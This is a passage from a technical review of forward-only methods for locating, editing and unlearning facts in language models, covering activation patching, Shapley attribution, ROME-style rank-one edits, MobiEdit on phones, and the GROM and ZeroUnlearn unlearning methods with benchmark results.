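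Several forward-only methods take much less compute than testing every component on every prompt. One is to patch large groups and split only those that have an effect. Suppose just one of the 1,024 attention heads matters. Patching the first 512 together, then the other 512, shows which half changes the output. That half is then split into two groups of 256, and so on. Ten rounds of two tests find the head in 20 passes instead of 1,024. If five heads matter, the search takes at most 84 passes.

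These numbers assume that the effects of the heads in a group accumulate. If one head raises the score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the group appears to do nothing and the search discards both. Patching 512 heads at once may also disrupt the model so much that every group seems important. Testing single layers first, then the heads inside the important layers, is less efficient in theory but avoids the most disruptive interventions.

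Random sampling gets information about every component from every pass. The corrector patches a random subset each time, then compares the average result of the passes that patched a given component with the average of those that did not:

estimated effect of i = average result with i patched − average result with i unpatched

If 10,000 passes each patch a random tenth of the components, and the results have a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate for each component has a standard error of about 0.003. That is accurate enough to find an effect of 0.05, but not one of 0.003. Each pass can use a different prompt, so covering more prompts requires no extra passes unless the results vary more. Kramár and colleagues also used sampling to check attribution patching, by putting an upper limit on the size of any effect it had missed.

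A third option is to test every component on a few prompts, then test only the most promising ones on the rest. Testing all 1,056 components on 5 prompts takes 5,280 passes. Testing the best 50 on the other 95 prompts takes 4,750 more, for a total of about 10,000. Kramár and colleagues tested a more careful version that keeps alternating between the two stages. A component that matters on only a few of the prompts may never make the shortlist, which is a problem if the fault itself is rare.

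### When two components do the same job

Suppose two components, A and B, can each produce a behaviour alone. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still works. Someone who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither matters, although removing both would stop the behaviour.

Restoring components in a corrupted run works better here, since restoring A alone brings the whole behaviour back. But it fails when the behaviour needs both A and B, because restoring only one does nothing. Patching in both directions is therefore worthwhile.

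The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with both cases by averaging. The calculation starts with every component switched off and switches them on one by one in some order. A component's value is the change in performance when it comes on, averaged over all possible orders. With two components, A and B, there are two orders. If either is enough, A scores 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, for an average of 0.5. If the behaviour needs both, those scores are reversed and the average is still 0.5.

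The Shapley value shows that A matters, but not which of the two situations the corrector faces. The corrector can tell them apart with an interaction score, which is the performance with both components on, minus the performance with only A, minus the performance with only B, plus the performance with neither.

| Measurement | Either A or B is enough | The behaviour needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
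| Gain from restoring A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction of A and B | −1 | +1 |

The interaction is often the more useful number for a correction. If either component alone can cause the fault, the corrector has to change both. If the fault needs both components, changing one is enough, and the corrector can pick the one whose removal causes fewer off-target changes.

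Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, turned this into a general method for locating functions, called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They demonstrated it on a model of a biological neural system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of a brain. The method works without gradients because it needs only the system's performance under different combinations of lesions (the neuroscience term for ablations). *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* had earlier used combined lesions to study small networks that steered evolved simulated agents. Its method predicted the effects of several simultaneous lesions significantly better than predictions from single lesions did.

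Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because two components have four combinations but 100 have about 10³⁰. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2006) presents versions of the Shapley value calculation that don't need every combination, and applies them to networks of up to 100 elements that controlled simulated foraging agents. The usual shortcut is to sample orderings of the components at random. For the 1,056 components above, 1,000 random orderings on a single prompt would take about a million passes, ten times as many as testing each component alone on 100 prompts.

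Using coarser components makes this method practical for much larger models. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the language model Mixtral-8x7B, treating each of its 256 experts as one unit. Experts are alternative MLP blocks, and the model uses a few of them for each token. Some experts turned out to be redundant.

Random sampling can also reveal redundancy if the removed subsets are large. Suppose either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce the behaviour. If each pass removes half of the components, B is missing in half of the passes that remove A, so A's estimated effect is 0.5. If each pass removes only a tenth, the estimate drops to 0.1. The halving search also suggests redundancy when removing a group destroys the behaviour but removing either half of it has no effect.

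### An evolved circuit with no visible connections

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, had to locate the working parts of a circuit that nobody had designed. The circuit was on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a block of 100 cells to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, running all 50 candidate circuits in each generation on the real chip. After about 4,100 generations, the circuit appeared to do this perfectly, even though it had no clock to time the tones with.

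Thompson first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output, which ruled out about half of the circuit. A program then picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, measured the circuit's performance, and left the clamp in place unless performance got worse. Repeating this left 32 cells that could not be clamped without making performance worse.

Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Clamping one of them severely impaired the circuit, even though no other cell used the output of its logic function. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Clamping identified these cells without any theory of how they worked, though someone relying on the wiring diagram would have discarded them.

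However, the program couldn't detect the small loss caused by clamping each of certain cells in one corner, and the combined loss was obvious by the time it had clamped them all. Thompson had to finish the search by hand, sometimes watching an oscilloscope for several minutes to catch a rare spike. Any search that removes parts one after another can accumulate small losses in this way. Comparing each new state with the original system, and not just with the previous state, at least makes the accumulated loss visible.

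The circuit also depended on the exact piece of silicon it ran on. When Thompson loaded it into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. For a system like this, a map of the important parts made in simulation or on another chip could be wrong. Neural networks on ordinary digital chips are much less prone to this problem, because the chip's designers have ensured that its cells behave as pure logic.

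### Does the location of a fact show where to edit it?

Hase and colleagues tested whether a corrector should edit the place where the model stores a fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, already knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME to write a false answer at each of those layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved.

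The size of the tracing effect and the success of the edit were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

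Those percentages are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. Hase and colleagues found that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, and the poor results at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. But they got the same result with other editing methods, including fine-tuning, with a second model and dataset, and with scores for paraphrased questions and for unrelated facts that should have stayed the same.

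They also tried editing tasks closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with noise in the subject's name, which is nearly the tracing experiment. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Their suggested explanation is that a transformer builds up information gradually over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could hold a given fact, and tracing finds the ones that do. If so, finding where a fact is held is different from finding where to edit it, because an edit at another layer may work just as well.

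Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing that MLP activations at the last token of the subject matter for factual recall, and ROME does work better at that token than at others. Their tests covered short English prompts about simple facts, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and compared whole layers instead of heads or neurons. Other editing methods have continued to use tracing, for example on common-sense judgements in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023).

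The parts identified can also depend on which examples the corrector chooses. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measured the importance of more than 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B while the model added pairs of numbers, covering all 64 combinations of lengths from one to eight digits. No two combinations gave the same ranking of connections. Sums with the longer number first relied on noticeably different connections from sums with the longer number second, and swapping the two numbers could change the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A corrector who traced an arithmetic fault using only one kind of sum might repair it only for that kind.

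Localisation is therefore best used to narrow down the candidates. The repair method CARE uses it to decide which neurons to search over, and the unlearning method GROM uses it to score whole layers. Programmers similarly compare the lines of code that run in passing and failing tests. The final choice should come from trying the edit in several places. Trying one edit at each of 32 layers and checking it on 300 prompts, some about the fault and some about things that should stay the same, takes 9,600 forward passes. That is less than a tenth of the number needed for the full patching sweep, and the test measures off-target changes directly.

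## Can a single fact be rewritten without backpropagation?

ROME, the rank-one editor, uses backpropagation only to find the new value vector. Forward passes alone can find it, but they take longer and the edit fails more often.

### ROME in four steps

Suppose the model should place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

1. **Locate.** Causal tracing suggests which layer and token to edit. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose the MLP block at layer 18 and the last token of the subject's name. The block consists of two matrices with a function h between them, and ROME edits the second matrix, W.
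2. **Compute the key.** The key k is the input that W receives at the last token of "Space Needle". The preceding words affect it slightly, so ROME averages it over 20 short random texts that end with the name.
3. **Find the value.** The value v is the output that W should give for this key. ROME overwrites the block's output with a trial vector, runs the rest of the model, and adjusts the vector until "Paris" becomes likely.
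4. **Insert.** ROME solves for a new matrix that maps k to v.

The loss in the third step is the negative logarithm of the probability of "Paris" plus a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". The penalty helps the model keep describing the Space Needle as a tower. ROME minimises this loss by gradient descent in at most 20 steps, and no weights change until the vector is ready. A whole edit took about two seconds on a workstation graphics card.

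Newer editors mostly still take the key directly from the activations but need optimisation to find the value. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes using gradient descent for the value. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and obtains the key and value in the same way.

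### Solving for the new matrix

ROME treats W as a memory that already holds many keys, the columns of a matrix K, and their values, the columns of V. It assumes that W is the least-squares fit, the matrix that makes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖² as small as possible. Such a matrix satisfies

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

C is the key covariance (strictly, an uncentred one), and it records which directions the stored keys use most. The new matrix Ŵ should keep the same squared error as small as possible while satisfying Ŵk = v exactly. A Lagrange multiplier Λ, a vector with one entry per output, enforces this condition:

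minimise ½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk − v)

Setting the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the equation for the old matrix leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and multiplying by the inverse of C gives the update:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ then follows from the condition Ŵk = v:

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The rank-one edit is the product of the column vector Λ and the row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Deriving the formula requires differentiating only a quadratic function of one matrix, once, by hand. The derivation doesn't involve the rest of the model, so the formula also holds in a network that has no gradient.

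Estimating C takes forward passes over ordinary text. Meng and colleagues collected 100,000 keys from Wikipedia articles. MEMIT, their later method for editing many facts at once, used 44 million tokens per edited layer, which *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts at 36 hours on one graphics card for GPT-J. Most of that work is unnecessary. C is invertible once it is estimated from as many independent keys as each key has entries, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J. Using only this minimum made edits worse, but using twice as many keys took seconds and gave edits nearly as good as the full 44 million tokens did for both models. Llama 2 7B needed about ten times the minimum.

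### Why nearby facts change too

A small example shows where off-target changes come from. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so every key initially maps to itself. The edit should map the key (1, 1) to the value (2, 0).

The old output is (1, 1), so the required change v − Wk is (1, −1). The denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is 1 + 1 = 2, which makes Λ = (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying Λ by the row (1, 1) and adding the result to W gives

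Ŵ = [[1.5, 0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

The new matrix maps (1, 1) to (2, 0), as intended. It still maps (1, −1) to (1, −1), because that key is orthogonal to the edited one. But it maps (1, 0) to (1.5, −0.5) instead of (1, 0), although nobody asked for that. For any other key q, the formula is

change in output = (v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every other key gets the same change as the edited key, scaled by how much the two overlap. For (1, 0), the factor is a half.

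The covariance C determines how much an edit changes the outputs for other keys. Suppose ordinary text uses the first direction more heavily, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The same edit then gives [[1.2, 0.8], [−0.2, 0.2]]. The output for the common key (1, 0) now moves by only a fifth of the full change, but the output for the rare key (0, 1) moves by four fifths, and the output for (1, −1), which didn't change before, moves as well. ROME protects what the model uses often at the expense of what it seldom uses, so a rare fact that must not change gets little protection.

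Every rank-one edit faces this trade-off. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that every rank-one change that makes W map k to v has the form (v − Wk)wᵀ / (wᵀk), so the only free choice is the vector w. Setting w = k changes the weights least overall. ROME uses w = C⁻¹k, which usually changes the weights more but the stored outputs less.

In a real model, similar subjects tend to have overlapping keys. Meng and colleagues therefore built a test set, CounterFact, that checks whether each edit also affects neighbouring subjects. If an edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower outside Paris, for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false facts. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the competing one.

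| Version of the model | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| One layer fine-tuned | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| One layer fine-tuned, with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was far better than fine-tuning at leaving facts about similar subjects unchanged. In a test that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, two competing editors also changed the physicist Robert Millikan's field to medicine, but ROME did not. However, ROME's edits work in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is in Paris doesn't teach it to name the Space Needle when asked about landmarks in Paris.

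Comparing two probabilities is also a lenient test. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) had edited models write their own answers and used another model to judge them. On a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a single ROME edit produced the new answer only 36% of the time, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 15.5% to 3%. The model sometimes started with the new answer and then reasoned its way back to the old one. After 100 successive edits, its accuracy on math problems fell from 53% to zero. Retrieving the new fact and putting it in the prompt gave the right answer 85% of the time, with no loss on unrelated questions and no change to the weights.

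These failures happened with exact gradients. A forward-only editor inherits them, because it writes to the same matrix using the same formula.

### Finding the value with paired forward passes

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MobiEdit*, kept ROME's key and its insertion formula and replaced gradient descent on the value vector with a zeroth-order method. Each step draws N random vectors u₁, …, u_N of the same length as v, with entries from a bell curve. For each one, the phone runs the model with the value moved slightly along uᵢ and again with the value moved the opposite way. The two losses give an estimate of the gradient:

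ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ [L(v + μuᵢ) − L(v − μuᵢ)] / (2μ) · uᵢ

Here L is ROME's two-part loss and μ sets the size of the move. The value vector then moves a small distance against the estimate, v ← v − ηĝ, where η is the step size, and the process repeats. For example, if μ = 0.1 and the losses are 2.30 and 2.26, the slope along uᵢ is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2, so v should move slightly in the direction opposite to uᵢ.

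Each pair of runs measures the slope in only one direction, so estimating the gradient takes more pairs when there are more entries to adjust. In Qwen2.5-3B, the model that Lu and colleagues edited, the value vector has 2,048 entries, and a random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.02 with the true gradient. In the space of all 3 billion weights, the correlation would be about 0.00002. With n entries and N pairs, the squared size of the estimate's random error is about n/N times that of the gradient. Reducing the error to the size of the gradient therefore takes about 2,000 pairs for the value vector and 3 billion for the full set of weights.

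This comparison is a worst case. A search can make progress with much noisier estimates, and evolution strategies can fine-tune whole language models when the loss depends mainly on a few directions. But searching for the value vector involves only 2,048 numbers from the start, and the insertion formula then converts them into a change to a matrix with more than 22 million weights.

The search still needed about 20 times as many steps as gradient descent. Lu and colleagues sped it up in two ways. Every 20 steps or so, their program checks whether the model already gives the new answer with enough confidence, and stops if it does. This cut the average time by over 40%. The program also stores the activations for the random texts that precede the fact, instead of recomputing them at every step, which saved another 20% to 30%. Some facts are much harder to write than others. At most a tenth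 of the successful edits took fewer than 100 steps, while more than a third took between 500 and 600.

### MobiEdit's results on three phones

Lu and colleagues ran MobiEdit on the neural processing units of two Xiaomi phones and a OnePlus 13. They took the edits from CounterFact and from ZsRE, a set of factual questions with paraphrases. MobiEdit scored 80.1 for edit success, 72.6 for locality (leaving unrelated knowledge alone) and 51.4 for portability (using the new fact in other contexts). MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a variant that confines its changes to directions the stored keys don't use, scored 13.9 points higher on edit success.

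MobiEdit's noisier search probably accounts for most of the gap between it and MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Lu, Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to MobiEdit editing a single layer while the other two edit several. But ROME also edits a single layer, and in the later version of their paper (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) it succeeded on 96% of edits at full precision, compared with 86% for MobiEdit.

The ranking reversed with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations. ROME dropped to 41%, while MobiEdit only fell to 80%. A backward pass multiplies the error signal by each layer's rounded weights in turn, so the rounding errors can compound. MobiEdit needs only two losses, which contain just the errors of a forward pass, but dividing by 2μ magnifies those errors, so μ can't be too small. ROME's result applies to a backward pass run entirely on quantized numbers. Someone with a full-precision copy of the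 model could find the value there and do much better than 41%.

MobiEdit cut memory use from 46 GB to 6.2 GB, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The 46 GB figure is for ROME running on llm.c, a training program that Lu and colleagues say does not optimise memory use, and the model's full-precision weights take up only about 12 GB. Without the saving, though, an edit would not fit on a phone with 16 GB of memory.

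Each edit took between 20 and 33 minutes, compared with 53 to 76 minutes for ROME on the phones' main processors. Lu and colleagues overstate the speed by calling this real-time editing, but it is fast enough for a task such as storing a user's new address overnight. Zheng and colleagues have since run backpropagation on two Qualcomm phone chips, so some phone owners may no longer need a forward-only method.

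### Targets for several layers from one search

Changing a single layer often can't make the whole edit, because the formula for inserting large batches of facts must also preserve old outputs. MEMIT therefore spreads each edit over several adjacent layers. It uses gradient descent to find one target at the last of these layers, then gives each earlier layer a share of the difference between that target and the current output.

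*From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that MEMIT's changes to earlier layers push partly in the wrong direction. In Llama 3 8B, where MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8, the paper measured how well a change at each layer kept its direction by the time it reached layer 8. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, a change at layer 7 scored 0.72 and one at layer 4 scored 0.34. After MEMIT had edited all five layers, 36% of the distance to the target remained.

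The alternative is to find the target at the first layer. Running the model forward with that target inserted produces activations at the later layers, which become the targets there. These targets are consistent with one another because they come from a single run. The remaining distance fell to 3%. With 2,000 CounterFact facts edited at once, accuracy on paraphrases rose from 48% to 61%. Off-target changes also fell. The edited model's top prediction on unrelated text matched the original's 82.7% of the time, up from 77.5%.

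Forward replay still needs a gradient to find the first target, but the remaining targets take one partial forward pass. A corrector without gradients could find the first target with MobiEdit's paired passes and get the others by replay, so editing five layers would take one slow search instead of five. Neither group tested this combination, and an error in the first target would carry into all the others.

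### Reading the value from a prompt

The search itself may be avoidable. A language model that reads "The Space Needle is in Paris" will usually answer accordingly, so its activations already contain something close to the desired value. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) builds on a proof that an MLP block can reproduce the effect of such a context without the context being there. Let a be the attention output that enters the block when the context is missing, and let δ be the amount by which the context changes it. The edit to the block's first matrix is

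ΔW = Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

This is ROME's formula with C as the identity, a as the key and W(a + δ) as the target. Two forward passes give a and δ, and the edit also needs a matching correction to a bias vector. The result is exact for one token in one prompt. A lasting edit has to work for many prompts, so the method averages over a set of examples, which makes the edit approximate. The method also can't write a fact into the weights if the model ignores that fact when it appears in the prompt.

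*CACHE-UK* (Lakra and Feng, 2026) uses a cruder shortcut to edit British financial facts. It takes the vector for the new answer's word as the target and subtracts the layer's current output from it, which requires no gradient or search. The edited model nearly always gave the new answer to the exact prompt but did so for only 28% of paraphrases, so it had mostly learned to produce a word in response to a particular sentence.

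### When rounding erases the edit

Solving for the new matrix doesn't guarantee that the model can store it. Suppose a matrix stores its weights as 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, and its largest weight is 0.8. One step is then 0.8 / 127, or about 0.0063. If the edit adds 0.001 to a weight, the change is about a sixth of a step, so rounding to the nearest step leaves the weight unchanged.

Small entries in an edit matter because there are so many of them. With a key of 6,400 entries, all equal to 1, adding 0.001 to every weight in a row raises that row's output by 6.4. But if 0.001 is less than half a rounding step, rounding removes the entire change. If only some entries of the edit are larger than half a step, rounding removes the rest. The stored change is then no longer rank-one, and it can alter the outputs for keys that were orthogonal to the edited one.

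The corrector could instead round at random, raising each weight by a full step with a probability of about 16%. The row's output would still rise by about 6.4, give or take 0.18. But its output for unrelated keys of the same size would also change randomly by about 0.18, even for keys that an exact edit would leave alone.

With 4-bit weights from −7 to 7, the step grows to 0.114. Lakra and Feng call this problem the resolution barrier, and avoid it by writing the edit into a small low-rank adapter beside the 4-bit weights. Their method scores 28% on paraphrases, compared with 12% to 22% for their adaptations of four other editors. The results come from a single run with no full-precision model for comparison, so they don't show how much of the poor performance is due to quantization.

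MobiEdit also avoids the barrier. It keeps the edited matrix and the value vector in floating point and quantizes everything else. This adds little compute, because the floating-point computations are only 0.89% of the total for Qwen2.5-3B. Its 80% success rate is therefore evidence about searching through a quantized model, but not much evidence about writing to a quantized matrix. The owner of an all-integer model, such as the one Sarkar and colleagues trained, would have to add a floating-point component or accept that weights can change only in whole integer steps. Adding a component may be fairly easy, since a rank-one edit is the smallest possible low-rank adapter. Even a chip with hard-wired weights could store the edit this way if it supports adapters.

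### What the model must contain

The insertion formula requires a matrix that multiplies an activation, and a corrector who can read that activation and either change the matrix or add to its output. The model doesn't have to be a transformer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* notes that any linear map can serve as a memory of keys and values, and tests ROME on three matrices within Mamba's layers.

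Finding a suitable matrix to edit isn't always enough in a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral. A small router selects the experts for each token, and an edit in one layer changes the input to routers in later layers. Editing a single fact can therefore send unrelated tokens to different experts. *MoEEdit* reports that editors designed for dense models change which experts are selected and make the model less stable.

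Networks with hard thresholds contain matrices, so the key and the insertion formula work unchanged. Finding the value is harder, because μ has to be large enough for the moves to cross some thresholds. ROME's formula doesn't apply to decision trees or most learned programs, because they have no matrix to edit.

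## Can a model be made to forget without gradients?

Forgetting is easier than rewriting in one respect. ROME needs a gradient, or a slow search, to find a value vector that makes the model say the Space Needle is in Paris. To make the model forget where the Space Needle is, almost any value that leads away from "Seattle" works, and a corrector can read a suitable direction from the weights. Forgetting is still difficult because the forget set is often a whole novel or years of news articles, and most of that text is ordinary words that the model still needs.

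### The usual objective

Retraining without the forget set gives exactly the right result, but Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, consider it generally infeasible for large language models. Most methods instead adjust the existing parameters θ to

minimise ℓ_f(θ) + λ ℓ_r(θ)

The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model no longer reproduces the forget set. The retain loss ℓ_r is low when the model still does well on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of the retain loss. Methods differ mainly in their choice of ℓ_f. Gradient ascent uses the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed and often leaves out the retain loss. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as a list of rejected answers and makes them less likely than they were in the original model. SimNPO is a variant that doesn't need the original model for comparison.

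The two losses depend on the same weights, so a change that stops a model from reciting a novel can easily damage its English. Nearly all standard methods follow the gradient of the combined loss because it shows, for billions of weights at once, which small changes reduce one loss without raising the other too much.

### Forgetting by least squares

*GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) replaces the search with one least-squares problem per edited layer. Like ROME, it treats a weight matrix W as a map from keys to outputs. A forward pass over the forget and retain sets records a key at every position where the model should forget or keep the next token. The s forget keys become the columns of a matrix X_f, and the r retain keys become those of X_r.

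GROM then looks for a matrix P to add to W. For retain keys, P should change nothing, so PX_r should be close to zero. For forget keys, PX_f should be close to D, a matrix whose columns are the desired changes in output. The problem is to

minimise (w_r/r)‖PX_r‖² + (w_f/s)‖PX_f − D‖² + μ‖P‖²

The weights w_r and w_f set the importance of retaining and forgetting, and μ penalises large edits. The unique solution is

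P\* = (w_f/s) D X_fᵀ A⁻¹, where A = (w_r/r) X_r X_rᵀ + (w_f/s) X_f X_fᵀ + μI

Here I is the identity matrix, and the term μI makes A invertible. A serves the same purpose as the key covariance C in ROME, and the formula again holds whether or not the rest of the model has a gradient.

For example, take a layer with two inputs and one output. The only retain key is (1, 0), the only forget key is (1, 1), and the output for the forget key should fall by 5. With w_f = 1, w_r = 10 and μ = 0.1, the output for the forget key falls by 4.55 and the output for the retain key by just 0.045. With w_r = 0, the drops are 4.76 and 2.38, so ignoring the retain set adds very little forgetting but changes the retained output much more. If the retain key is also (1, 1) and w_r = 10, no choice of P can separate the two identical keys, and the formula lowers both outputs by only 0.45.

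The same thing happens in real models. When Batorski and colleagues set w_r to zero on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its utility score dropped from 0.60 to zero. Setting w_r to 16 times its tuned value cut the forgetting score from 0.91 to 0.37.

### Choosing what the layer should output instead

ROME would find the columns of D by gradient descent. GROM writes them down directly, using one of two recipes.

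Token suppression is for models that recite text. For a forget position j, the desired change is

d_j = −β α_j u_j

The vector u_j is the direction that most directly raises the score of the token to forget. It comes from the model's last matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary and converts the final activations into logits. The number β sets the strength, and α_j limits the suppression to tokens that are distinctive of the forget set:

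α_j = max(0, 1 − share of the token in the retain set / share in the forget set)

A name that makes up 0.5% of the forget set and 0.05% of the retain set gets a weight of 0.9, and a word equally common in both gets zero. Without this weighting, GROM's overall score on a collection of news articles fell from 55.5 to 42.1.

Suppressing tokens does little on a multiple-choice exam, where the answer is only a letter. GROM instead uses representation corruption here, which sets every column of D to the same random direction u, multiplied by a strength c. The layer then produces meaningless output for anything that resembles the forget set. Because the columns are identical, the solution simplifies to w_f c u(A⁻¹x̄)ᵀ, where x̄ is the average forget key. This rank-one edit has the same structure as ROME's.

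### Where the edit can go

A transformer keeps a running state for each token, and every layer adds its output to that state. Adding P to W changes the product Wx by exactly Px, so if the model adds Wx straight to the running state, the state also changes by Px. The second matrix in an MLP block and the output matrix of an attention block both work this way. The model's last matrix produces the logits, so adding P to it changes them by Px.

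The first matrices in an MLP block don't qualify because their outputs pass through a nonlinear function before they reach the running state, so D no longer determines what arrives there. In a test on hazardous biology questions, editing one of these matrices, or the query matrix of an attention block, gave a final score of 0.46, the same as the unedited model's. Editing the second MLP matrix gave 0.63.

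To choose the layers for token suppression, GROM multiplies each MLP block's output by the last matrix's row for the correct next token. The result is the block's direct contribution to that token's logit. The layer score is the average contribution on the forget set, weighted by α, minus the average on the retain set:

S = F − R

GROM edits the run of adjacent layers with the highest average score, recomputing the keys after each edit. For the Harry Potter novels, it selected the last four of the model's 32 layers, and editing them gave an overall score of 76.3. Editing four random layers gave 71.6, and editing the first four gave 46.5. The layer score measures which layers write the unwanted token, so it is more closely related to the edit than causal tracing, which was a poor guide to where ROME should edit.

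### GROM's results and side effects

MUSE, a standard test of unlearning, has two parts. In MUSE Books, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but retain the information in a fan wiki about the same fictional world. In MUSE News, it must forget some BBC articles and retain others. Verbatim memory measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage from the forget set matches the original text, and the knowledge scores come from questions about the content. The times are for one H100 graphics card.

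| Test | Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Original | 99.56 | 58.32 | 67.01 | |
| | Retrained without the forget set | 14.30 | 28.90 | 74.50 | |
| | SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 48.27 | 53.8 |
| | GROM | 2.40 | 36.89 | 65.56 | 0.3 |
| News | Original | 58.29 | 62.93 | 54.31 | |
| | Retrained without the forget set | 20.75 | 33.32 | 53.79 | |
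| | SimNPO | 2.34 | 44.84 | 39.65 | 36.3 |
| | GROM | 15.68 | 24.01 | 26.37 | 0.3 |

On Books, GROM nearly eliminated recitation and lost only 1.45 points of retained knowledge, but it left some knowledge of the novels in place. A model retrained without the novels still scores 28.90 on knowledge of them, and GROM moved the original model's score only about three quarters of the way to that level. On News, GROM removed more than half of the knowledge it should have kept, a worse result than SimNPO's.

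Batorski and colleagues rank GROM first on both parts, but the ranking depends on how they combine the scores. A third of the forgetting score comes from a privacy test, which checks whether an attacker can tell texts in the forget set from texts the model never saw. GROM did very well on this test. Without it, SimNPO would lead by 58.0 to 53.3 on News and by 74.1 to 73.0 on Books. GROM is clearly faster, however. A corrector can try a hundred settings in the time SimNPO takes to run once, which makes tuning much easier.

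On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, GROM lowered accuracy on biosecurity questions from 73% to 29%, not far above guessing. As a side effect, accuracy on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, fell from 65% to 55%. The gradient methods reduced MMLU accuracy further, to 44% with SimNPO and 51% with NPO.

A single utility score can also hide off-target changes. Batorski and colleagues tested GROM on the same 200 invented authors that Huang and colleagues used to test offset unlearning, which corrects a model's logits with two small models. When GROM made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget 10 of the authors, utility stayed at 0.62, but some of the nine measures combined in that score rose while others fell. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones dropped from 0.98 to 0.83 for the 190 invented authors it was meant to retain, and from 0.93 to 0.72 for real authors.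 SimNPO did better on real authors (0.90) but much worse on the 190 invented ones (0.54).

### Erasing single facts by projection

*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds on knowledge editing and handles smaller requests, typically about 50 facts. Each fact must be written as a subject, a relation and an object, whereas GROM can work from plain text. ZeroUnlearn gives each subject's key a new, neutral output, such as the one for the end of a text. It is also designed to remove the old output completely.

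To do so, it multiplies W by a matrix instead of adding one. Let the columns of M_f be the layer's old outputs for the facts to forget, and let the columns of V be perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions. The matrix

Π = I − VVᵀ

removes those directions from any vector. ZeroUnlearn's new matrix is ΠBW, where a least-squares formula gives B. The formula balances the neutral outputs for the forgotten facts against the old outputs for 100,000 samples of general text. Whatever the input, the edited layer can no longer produce anything along the old directions.

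That last property is also a weakness, since unrelated facts may use the same directions. On CounterFact, ZeroUnlearn reduced the average probability that Qwen3 4B gave the old answer from 14.4% to zero, and from 14.1% to 2.2% for paraphrases, but accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell from 12.8% to 9.4%. MEMIT, an ordinary fact editor, reduced the same probabilities to 0.8% and 3.8% with no noticeable effect on neighbours. On ZsRE, the question set that MobiEdit also used, ZeroUnlearn left most of the knowledge in place. The score for old answers in Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 40.4 to 32.7, while GROM reduced it to 4.1 in the same test and preserved neighbouring facts slightly better.

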